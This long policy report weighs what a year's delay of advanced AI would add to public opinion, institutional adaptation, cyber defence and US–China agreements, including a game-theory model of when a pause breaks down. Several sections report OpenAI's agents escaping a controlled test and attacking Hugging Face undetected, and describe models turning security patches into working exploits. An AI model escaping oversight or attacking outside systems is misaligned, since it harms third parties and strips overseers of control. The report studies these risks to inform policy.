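In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it, and the comparison doesn't show which. Exposure to AI also won't necessarily grow, since the share of Annenberg's respondents who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the two surveys.

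### Before and after the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best recent test of whether failures change public opinion. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. The agents had escaped from a controlled test, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company knew at first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

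Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that the summer's hacks made AI safety problems real and that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made concern about them mainstream. Polls provide little evidence of a large shift in public opinion. Pew's latest survey ended two weeks before the attack, and Annenberg's ended the day before OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, so neither measured opinion after that link was made.

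Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the only clear before-and-after comparison. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and in late September 53% did. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports a March sample of 1,397 adults and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the true share is unlikely to have risen by more than about three points.

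That question may be a poor way to detect a rise in fear, however, because a person can find chatbots useful every day and still have become much more afraid of agents that escape from tests. Quinnipiac asked about that kind of danger in September and found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier result for the same question. YouGov's figures from before the incident are lower, but they don't show that concern has since risen, because YouGov asked a more extreme question, about AI causing the end of the human race.

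Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times reports that 39% thought so in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. That was the highest share so far, up from 36% in August, but a three-point change between samples of this size could easily be due to chance. Both polls were taken after the attack.

The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast doesn't show a jump either. In late September, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Another pollster found 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Early in the year, six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to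 Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. The pollsters and questions differed, so these results can't establish a fall, but most people evidently held this view before the incident.

Even a clear rise by September would have had several possible causes. Coxon had resigned, company leaders had called for a slowdown, and OpenAI had cancelled the release of a new model over safety concerns. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown. The incident may have mattered more through its influence on company leaders such as Amodei, who gave it as a reason for wanting a slower pace, than through its direct effect on the public.

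Worry about jobs clearly rose in 2026, but much of the rise came earlier. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before. Quinnipiac's similar figure for AI had already risen from 21% to 30% by March.

### Concern without better judgement

Quinnipiac also found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents expecting more harm than good from AI grew by 11 points and the share using AI for research grew by 14, but self-rated knowledge of AI didn't rise.

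People's policy preferences also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found very few who wanted to stop AI development completely. Two weeks later, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents said development of powerful systems should stop until someone can evaluate their safety. Both answers can be sincere, but they give legislators little guidance on what to put in a bill.

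With more time, AI could become another issue on which people take their opinion from their party, which could make their judgement worse. Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the two were level at 50% and 51%, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a summary of Pew's results. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too fast. The two polls asked different questions, but it would be unsurprising if Democrats had grown warier under a president who opposes slowing AI.

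CBS found that views on AI don't yet closely follow party. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI better, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. This leaves room for a bipartisan law and means neither party has an established advantage to defend on the issue.

AI companies can also use the extra time to lobby. Vox reported in 2023 that OpenAI publicly asked for regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its rules. A handful of companies with billions at stake can keep lobbying for years, and can easily outlast a majority that worries about AI but votes on other issues.

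AI systems may shape what people believe about AI. About 21% of Americans used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the 2026 elections, and 12% to get information about how to vote. If chatbots mislead people, or their makers tune them to favour certain policies, wider use could make voters feel better informed while their judgement gets worse. These polls can't show whether that is happening, but the possibility is a reason not to count every rise in familiarity with AI as a gain in public understanding.

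### What a year would add

Suppose first that people learn about AI mainly by using it. If past trends continue, a year of delay would add at most about three points to self-rated knowledge and move opinions of what AI can do by about two points per task. It would add almost nothing to overall concern, which is still at the level Pew found in 2023. These estimates assume that companies keep releasing newer systems to the public. People also learn more from everyday use about homework, jobs and wrong answers than about loss of control. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test that the public couldn't see.

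If people learn mainly from failures, the value of the extra year depends on what goes wrong in it. Another incident like the one in July might shift broad public opinion by a few points or not at all, and a quiet year could reverse earlier gains. In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults YouGov surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. By late 2024, a smaller YouGov survey found 36%, as MarketingProfs reports. Concern rose again during 2025, according to YouGov (2025), so it seems to fluctuate.

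Raising the share of Americans who are concerned about AI by a few percentage points would change little, because most already want stricter rules. An extra year would be worth much more if it made AI an issue people vote on. So far, AI has moved fastest in that direction because of data centres, but politicians can satisfy voters on data centres with rules about noise, electricity and where companies may build, without requiring anyone to test a model.

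## How institutions and the economy adapt to AI

Institutions can adopt some protections against AI without voters' attention or a new regulator. A bank can phone a customer before releasing a large transfer, and a school can move essays into a supervised exam hall. Hospitals can install security updates, health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks, and courts can make lawyers check citations from a chatbot. Employers can retrain people whose tasks AI has taken over. These changes reduce the harm from existing AI without altering the AI itself.

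### Where adaptation can stop a harm

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) take as given what AI systems can do and who has access to them, and ask what the rest of society can change. They call these changes adaptation. They expect limits on AI systems to get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, though they don't oppose such limits. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed it could match the model for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used to train GPT-3.

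Their framework traces a harm through five steps: developers create a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Limits on AI systems act on development and diffusion, while adaptation acts on the last three steps.

A criminal might use a chatbot to write emails that trick employees of an arms manufacturer into revealing their passwords. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example if the company hides its staff's contact details or the police reliably catch such criminals. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, through staff training or software that flags suspicious emails. Remedy limits the damage after the criminal gains access, for example if the company keeps false documents on its servers alongside the real ones.

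The effects of the three multiply. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $50,000, the yearly loss is $5 million. Halving the attempts, the success rate and the cost per success reduces it to $625,000, an eighth, although none of the three measures is impressive alone. (The numbers are invented.)

This works less well for irreversible harms. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a society that gradually hands its important decisions to AI systems. Their remedy is to remove harmful systems from those roles, which is possible only while people still have the power to do it. Their defences against this harm include alignment research, which the N/T formula already counts.

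Adapting to a risk is a repeated cycle of assessing it, choosing a response, carrying that response out and measuring whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues point out that even when a risk and its remedy are known, people may not act because the knowledge doesn't reach those who need it, organisations lack money and skills, or countries fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, so an extra year would probably have made little difference.

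### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the time available for this work an "adaptation buffer". A new capability is expensive at first, and only a few companies have it. The cost of reproducing it then falls quickly, until people can run it on their own computers. Before that happens, defenders can prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do.

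She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models, whatever those can do at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A government can track the few companies that train the most advanced models, but to keep a fixed capability out of reach, it would have to watch more and more people as the cost of developing it fell. She would rather use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring, though she calls these suggestions a sketch by a non-expert.

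Researchers can estimate the buffer's length by comparing closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can often strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that on its index of general capability, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

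*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in hacking skills. The institute gave models 70 short security tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

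The Decoder reports a similar estimate of 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking skills in October 2026. That doesn't show the gap is widening again, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. Its simulated networks also lacked active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. The results don't show how soon open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had seen.

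### How long defenders need

Four to seven months is short compared with the time organisations take to repair their software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit. The security-rating company Bitsight (2024) found that organisations took 175 days to fix half the catalogued flaws it had detected in their systems, and 621 days to fix half the other flaws.

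Finance is quicker than most sectors. It takes about four months to fix catalogued flaws, 55 days less than the global norm, according to Bitsight's *CISA KEV performance in the Financial Sector*. But before firms can install a fix, someone has to find the flaw, and Anthropic describes a software industry convention that gives developers 90 days before the finder makes it public. If a developer uses all 90 days and finance firms then take four months, about seven months pass before even half the affected systems are safe, which uses up all of AISI's longer estimate.

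Even this may be optimistic. CISA's catalogue lists only flaws that attackers have already exploited, so a flaw that defenders find first is in the group that takes 621 days to fix, although organisations fix severe flaws sooner.

Verizon's yearly report on data breaches shows that organisations are getting slower at repairing known software flaws. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch a catalogued flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days, and the share of these flaws that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The data end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so the models of 2026 didn't cause the decline. The typical organisation faced about 50% more serious flaws than a year earlier. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. (His employer, Qualys, supplied the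 repair data and sells security software.) These organisations had an extra year, but their position got worse because the work grew faster than their capacity to do it.

A well-staffed defender with early access to a new model can move much faster. In April 2026, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws it had found using Anthropic's Mythos model (Schneier 2026, *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Mozilla benefited from a deliberate effort to give defenders time to fix flaws before the model's general release. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

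However, Schneier (2026) observes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that developers had patched almost none of the flaws found. He also distrusts the figures because Anthropic won't release the details. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that some programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws have already closed because of backlogs of reports, including the one run by cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

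Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who found that his AI agents could locate a flaw from little more than a rumour of it. Mozilla can send updates directly to its users, but a hospital may first have to check that an update won't disable a scanner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* contrasts a ransomware gang that changes tactics in a week with a hospital that can't change that quickly.

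### What a slowdown does to the buffer

Whether delaying advanced AI by a year gives defenders an extra year depends on who slows down and when. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the leading companies, which would reach some dangerous capability in three months without a slowdown.

| What happens from today | Leading companies have the capability | Open-weight models have it | Buffer |
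|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | month 3 | month 9 | 6 months |
| All developers stop for a year, then resume | month 15 | month 21 | 6 months |
| Only the leading companies halve their pace | month 6 | month 9 | 3 months |
| All developers halve their pace | month 6 | month 18 | 12 months |
| Nobody slows down, but open-weight developers hold back release for six months | month 3 | month 15 | 12 months |

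If everyone stops for a year, both the demonstration of a dangerous capability and the first attacks using it come later, so the buffer between them stays the same length. Defenders gain a year only if they already know what is coming and start work before the capability appears. Toner therefore counts better forecasting as a way to lengthen the buffer. In early 2025, she thought preparation should begin at once for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's own tests had given enough warning of them. If people recognise a danger only after a demonstration, the pause gives them no extra time to prepare for it specifically, though any general improvement in defences during that year would still help.

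In this example, a slowdown by the leading companies alone leaves defenders worse off. Attackers still get the capability in month 9, but defenders get the most advanced tools three months later than they otherwise would. The real effect would probably be smaller, because open-weight developers learn partly from closed models, for instance by training on their output, so they would slow down somewhat too.

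If all developers halve their pace, the buffer doubles and new dangers arrive further apart. The spacing helps because the same security staff can deal with more threats if they come one at a time. Toner is pessimistic about a world that faces several new threats and an economic upheaval within a few years.

Holding back open-weight releases has the most direct effect, and Toner favours delays of a year or two over permanent restrictions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that extraordinary restrictions have severe downsides. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though there was a scarce material to track. Open-weight models also help defenders. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

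Organisations can also make better use of the buffer they have. Finance firms would gain as much from cutting their repair time from four months to three as from another month of buffer. Deadlines seem to help. CISA sets them for US federal agencies, which are 56% more likely to meet them than other organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*. Agencies may differ from companies in other ways, but setting a deadline is much less disruptive than slowing down an industry.

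### Learning from AI in use

Mozilla's experience also supports an objection to delay. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla says its security work changed within a few months, partly because the models improved and partly because its staff learned to steer them and filter out false alarms. The staff could hardly have learned this without capable models to practise on. If Mythos had arrived a year later, they would have learned it a year later. Attackers would have had to wait too, so both sides might have ended up in the same position, only a year later.

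Most institutions may need experience with AI before they can adapt to it. A judge who has never seen a filing with invented citations has little reason to write a rule about them, and an employer can't easily tell which skills its staff will need until it has tried the tools. If all adaptation came from experience, postponing AI would postpone adaptation by the same amount.

A slowdown in the development of new models need not slow the spread of existing ones, which many organisations have barely begun to use. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that pace, the share would reach about 28% after another year, even if no better model appeared. The pace might not hold without new models, since some firms adopt AI only because a new model can do something the old ones couldn't.

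A rise in AI use doesn't necessarily mean that more firms are prepared for AI. The survey figure counts a shop that writes advertisements with a chatbot the same as a bank that checks every payment with AI. Higher adoption does suggest that more managers have seen AI make mistakes and that more firms could quickly start using AI defences. It doesn't show whether a firm could recognise a cloned voice on the phone or keep working if its AI supplier failed. Some uses also create new dangers, such as letting an AI agent move money. Criminals can also use AI against the 78% of firms that don't use it.

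Continued use of existing models therefore answers only part of the objection. Banks can learn to deal with cloned voices from the models of 2026, and a year without major changes might even help, because a rule written for today's tools would stay relevant for longer. But banks can't learn from today's models how to handle abilities those models lack. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a few users first and widens access gradually, as Anthropic does with its early access programme. This lets some institutions learn from a new capability before everybody has it.

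### Preparations that can't wait

Some preparations are worth more if they are made before transformative AI arrives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can do research as well as people, it may compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

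If AI sped up technological progress, institutions wouldn't speed up to match. During the COVID pandemic, a key US meeting on authorizing the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is a rule that the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology were advancing ten times as fast, a month's wait would cover ten months of change at today's pace, and a legislature that needed a year to pass a law would face ten years' worth.

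MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems besides alignment can be left for aligned superhuman AI to solve, but not those that arise before such AI exists or those where the chance to act disappears early. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Early decisions, such as the first rules on the legal status of digital beings, can set precedents that are hard to change. Other preparations take a long time, such as reforming a slow bureaucracy so that it can use advanced AI.

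Some of the work of finding software flaws and writing patches can probably wait, because AI is already good at it and improving. Work that depends on people and physical equipment is harder to postpone. Hospitals have to replace old machines and practise working without their computers, and factories need time to produce protective equipment. Drug development would also speed up less than software development, because it relies on slow experiments.

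As with governance capacity, a year of delay is most useful for slow preparations that somebody has already started. Starting early risks preparing for the wrong thing, as the EU might have done if it had finished its AI Act before chatbots became common. This risk is smaller for preparations that help against many dangers. Stockpiled masks work against both natural and engineered viruses, whereas a two-year retraining course may prepare people for jobs that AI has taken over by the time they finish.

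## Agreements between countries

Limits on AI development are harder for a government to adopt alone than measures like stockpiling masks or repairing its hospitals' software, because a country that holds back its own developers may lose its lead to one that doesn't. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

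### What time adds at each step

Governments need a shared view of the danger before they can agree on anything. The New Indian Express describes a model of an AI race between two countries, built by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower speeds up to overtake it. This outcome ends if the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips.

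Such fear probably grows with evidence that both governments find credible, so a year without new evidence may add little to it. The ambition to win can also grow in the meantime. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and in the Leuven model, an agreement is rational in fewer situations when the winner's prize is bigger.

Money can speed up the engineering work needed for inspection methods, but negotiation depends more on calendar time because officials have to meet, draft and consult their capitals. Enforcement needs intelligence services that can detect a breach, and governments willing to respond with sanctions or by restarting their own programmes.

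A signed treaty may win approval at home within weeks or not at all. A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty seven weeks after its signature in 1963, but in 1999 it rejected a ban on all nuclear tests that President Clinton had signed three years earlier. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor can drop it more easily than a treaty, so an election can help or hurt these agreements too.

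### How long earlier treaties took

| Treaty | First step | Work on the final text | Signed | In force | Years from first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958: test ban talks open in Geneva | under two weeks in July 1963 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4.9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961: the UN General Assembly calls for an agreement | about three years from the first US draft | July 1968 | March 1970 | 8.3 |
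| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | June 1974: two chemists warn that the chemicals destroy ozone | nine months from December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 14.5 |

Drafting took only a small part of the time in two of the three cases. In the test ban talks, the two sides disagreed about inspections for years. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. They settled that summer, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

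The New Indian Express points out that the treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. An AI agreement may have no part that is as easy to verify, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. If negotiators can't leave out the activity that is hard to detect, five years may be too short an estimate.

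The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained countries without nuclear weapons and let five countries keep theirs. An agreement on advanced AI would have to restrain the countries leading in AI. AI chips may be easier to control than nuclear materials, though. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many of the steps in making AI chips can be done by only one to three companies. He still expects comparable institutions for AI to take years or decades to build, and recommends starting with small measures such as a chip registry.

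The ozone treaty is the least similar to an AI agreement, because chemical companies could sell substitutes and a country that cheated gained no military advantage. All three examples are also treaties that succeeded, so their average makes agreement look faster than it usually is. The ban on all nuclear tests, which the US Senate rejected, has never entered into force.

### Where the United States and China stand

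In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI systems that do AI research, and wanted governments to be able to slow that research if necessary.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, noted that the letter gave no specific justification for its claims. IFP found evidence that companies are rapidly automating their research but thought it much less clear how much this would speed up AI progress. Like Winter and Bullock, it concluded that governments should prepare before a crisis.

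The United States and China took a first step in September. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the incident channel again at a summit of Pacific countries on 18 and 19 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, a day before the summit began, neither government had said publicly who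 would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an "incident". In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche thinks a hotline could help in cases like the OpenAI hacks, but he doesn't see how either government would convince the other that an AI agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

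A channel for the American and Chinese governments to report AI incidents to each other might help create a shared view of the danger, because American officials may take a Chinese warning about a Chinese model more seriously than a warning from campaigners at home. Both governments would have to report embarrassing failures for this to work, and the channel wouldn't limit anyone's AI development.

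### Preparing inspections in advance

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to limits on AI development. IFP reports that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on its technical side, which mostly concerns chips and data centres. With today's methods, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. IFP therefore fears that an attempt to slow only the most dangerous research could turn into a pause on everything.

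IFP recommends that CAISI and the AI industry lead a consortium that decides what inspectors must be able to check, and by when. The consortium would lend hardware to researchers, since a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. It would also build a pilot data centre whose activities outsiders could verify. IFP suggests a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. Intelligence agencies would learn to find data centres that a rival hasn't declared.

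IFP recommends that the United States and China use their new dialogue to write guidelines on automated AI research and to discuss which verification methods each would accept. Such guidelines have a precedent, since companies from both countries signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

One of IFP's models for the technical work is Project Vela, a US military research programme for detecting nuclear tests. It began in 1959, four years before the test ban treaty.

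So few people work on verification that hiring more could replace a good deal of delay. By the N/T formula, if 50 people work on it and five years are left, a year of delay is equivalent to adding only ten researchers. The real figure is probably higher, because teams have to build a device before others can try to defeat it, and then rebuild it. Even so, as with CAISI, more funding would cost much less than slowing down AI.

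Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also want countries to prepare before they agree on limits. They call for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development on demand. People who disagree about whether to stop AI could still agree that humanity should be able to stop it. Barnett and Scher expect to need the switch, possibly for decades, whereas IFP thinks a well-designed limit might still allow much faster progress than today's.

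### Two plans that rely on an agreement

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, released its Plan A in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, but can slow it down until the world is ready. The project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan and calls it "plausible enough to aim for". In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

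In Plan A, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI continues to improve under joint regulation until it reaches the level of top human experts in 2035. The countries then pause its development until 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities. Research is open to both sides, so neither can keep a better algorithm to itself. The regulators therefore try to make most progress come from larger training runs, which are easier to control than ideas.

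The plan leaves little room for slow diplomacy. Negotiators would have about three years from the plan's publication, less than any of the three treaties took from its first step, and would finish only a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The talks could therefore run at most a year late. If something else delayed superintelligence by a year, they could run up to two years late.

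Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI progress have criticized the plan and reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replies that people can enjoy the growth AI could bring only if they avoid the risks.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, published their draft agreement in November 2025. Plan A lets AI improve for years after the agreement, but the MIRI draft would stop that improvement before AI could automate AI research, and the halt might last decades.

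The MIRI draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make inspections less reliable. A council would govern it, with the United States and China as its first members.

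Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the US lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. They believe it would work if countries adopted it today, but might not later, because chips could spread and developers could find ways to build dangerous AI with less computing power.

According to IFP, the efficiency with which developers use computing power for training may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP a year from now would produce a model as capable as a run of 10^25 FLOP would today. If negotiators took an extra year and kept the same limit on training compute, it would be ten times looser in practice. They could lower the limit, but would then have to monitor many more people and machines.

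### How an agreement can weaken with time

In late 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests, without inspections, while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a large series of tests, which it must have spent months preparing during the talks. An AI pause would carry a similar risk, and a model by the economist Li Gan shows how that risk could grow the longer the pause lasts.

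Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly starts improving its AI again, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. The response window is the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement, before the breach becomes decisive. In Gan's main example, a restart takes no time, so the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up.

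One might expect a follower six months behind to catch up in six months. In Gan's example it needs 12, because 81% of its progress at the start comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. If its own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap *G* each month and copying closes a share *d* of whatever gap remains, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d.

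When copying initially adds about four times as much as the follower's own research, this comes to twice the original lag.

But the follower's own research speeds up during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months and that research speed grows with its square root. A secret programme that starts in month 12 does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. It catches up in 8.61 months, which is more than half the time the earlier programme needs, because the copying doesn't speed up. A programme that starts in month 24 needs 5.74 months, although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

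Gan then asks whether both countries would still want the agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, both go back to racing. With a 32% chance of discovery, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Monitoring therefore has to provide at least that chance of discovery within the response window. A shorter window costs more because it requires more intensive monitoring to reach 32%.

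Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, since that is all it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the response window is 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but it would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

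The date depends heavily on the details of the example:

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
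| The leader would get 55% of control after a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| The countries are equal, and a secret gain worth 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Matched safety research makes cooperation less dangerous, which raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country will spend a little more on monitoring. With monitoring at half the cost, the example runs only to month 31.8 of an assumed 36-month pause, because after that the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up.

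### What the dates rest on

The window shrinks because computing power grows, but the dates come from numbers that Gan chose, so month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to control over AI. He also assumes the cost of monitoring, the risk of catastrophe in each outcome, the growth rate of computing power, and a fixed 12 months for the follower to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

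The model also treats overtaking as decisive. But with these numbers, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI in the model first, in month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it, for example to gain a military advantage. If it can't, the leader has much more time than the table shows.

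Gan's model also leaves out false alarms by inspectors. It assumes the only downside of monitoring is the resources it uses, although governments often refuse inspections because inspectors would learn their secrets. With just enough monitoring to deter a rational government, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

The risk of catastrophe can also make the agreement unstable. Under the scenario's estimates, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race, so the follower can break the agreement without fearing a response. The leader's threat to race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. If the danger is much lower, cooperation is worth less, and at the normal monitoring cost it ends almost at once. More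 fear therefore doesn't always help sustain an agreement, though the Leuven model suggests it helps countries reach one.

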